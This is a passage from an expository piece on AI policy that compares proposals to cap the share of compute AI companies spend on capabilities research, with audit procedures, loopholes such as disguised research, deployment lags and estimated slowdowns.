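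But METR's figure leaves only 20 percent for everything other than AI labour. Even if all of that came from research compute, a sixfold increase in labour would have come with only about 1.7 times as much research compute, relative to the old trend. That seems low for a company that could benefit from many more experiments. The share due to AI labour is therefore probably between 44 and 80 percent. Part of the disagreement is about accounting, because one could credit an experiment that AI made possible either to the AI or to the chips that ran it.

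The AI systems that design experiments run on chips, as the experiments do. A limit on research compute that covers both would therefore restrict most of what made Anthropic faster, on either account of how much each contributed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a strong version of this conclusion with a simple model of research, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. This result depends on assuming that experiments drive progress in methods. If AI labour could largely replace experiments, a cap that covered only experiments would do much less.

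### Capping the share of compute used for research

Dean and Larsen published the most detailed proposal in November 2026. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. It could use the rest to serve customers, monitor for misuse and do safety research. The capped share includes experiments, data preparation, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes the compute used for customer conversations that the company later trains on.

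An auditor would verify the figures through what the proposal calls verified compute allocation disclosures. The process has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and who started it. For research jobs it also records the code and data.

2. It converts different chips into a common unit and classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities. AI systems do much of the classifying, and people check some of it by hand. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

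3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.

4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities. Cutting that share to 15 percent would leave less than a quarter as much compute for this work. Under Tadepalli's model, progress in methods would fall to about half its pace if labour stayed the same, and to less than a quarter if AI labour fell in proportion. One estimate for a tenfold cut, covering experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, is that progress would be about six times slower. For a cut of that size, Tadepalli's model would give a slowdown of 2.8 times if labour stayed the same and 10 times if AI labour fell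 in proportion.

The slowdown would be temporary, because the cap is a share of a growing total. If the example company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the 15 percent cap will equal its original research budget after about thirteen months. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by one year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

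### Hidden research and other loopholes

A research cap has to separate capabilities work from everything else a company runs on its chips. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could be safety research and also make the model more useful.

Dean and Larsen also concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies doing research on outside compute or classifying capabilities work as something else, and note that this can happen without deliberate deception. The logs would also contain no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data, so an auditor couldn't read those conversations to check for disguised research.

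Dean and Larsen think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or two fifths more than the cap allows. That is still more precise than most outside estimates of the compute used in a single training run. To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real legal liability.

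An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a safety project also advanced capabilities. A company would gain little from passing off capabilities research as safety research if competitors could read it. However, publication could spread useful methods, so this approach works best if companies actually avoid such research.

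Another option is a deployment lag, which stops a company from using its newest models for research. Lifland and colleagues suggested that any model used for research should have finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term. A lag alone would leave experiments unrestricted. It would still require an audit because, as Lifland points out, someone would have to check that no hidden chips were running the newest model.

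*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study where the compute for safety research should come from. In the model, taking it from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under more optimistic assumptions. The best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. This seems to weaken the case for a research cap, but the model limits in advance how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show how useful a much longer delay would be.

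### Slowing down and staying behind

A cap on research compute covers the search for better methods and the use of AI to speed up that search, both of which limits on single training runs leave out. But it measures whether a lab has slowed down, not whether it is behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had a total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 15 percent cap would let it use 255,000 for research. A competitor with 300,000 that used two thirds of them for research would have only 200,000. OpenAI could therefore obey the cap and still do more research than a competitor that ignored it.

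A lab that adopted the cap alone could therefore show that it had given up research it could have done, but not that its models would stay behind the frontier. To show that, it would also need to compare its models with those of its rivals. A limit on single runs could still serve as a backstop, as in a related proposal that combines a cap on total research compute with a tax below the cap and a maximum size for any one run. A run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for three months is much harder to hide from an auditor than many small experiments, which are easy to pass off as other work.
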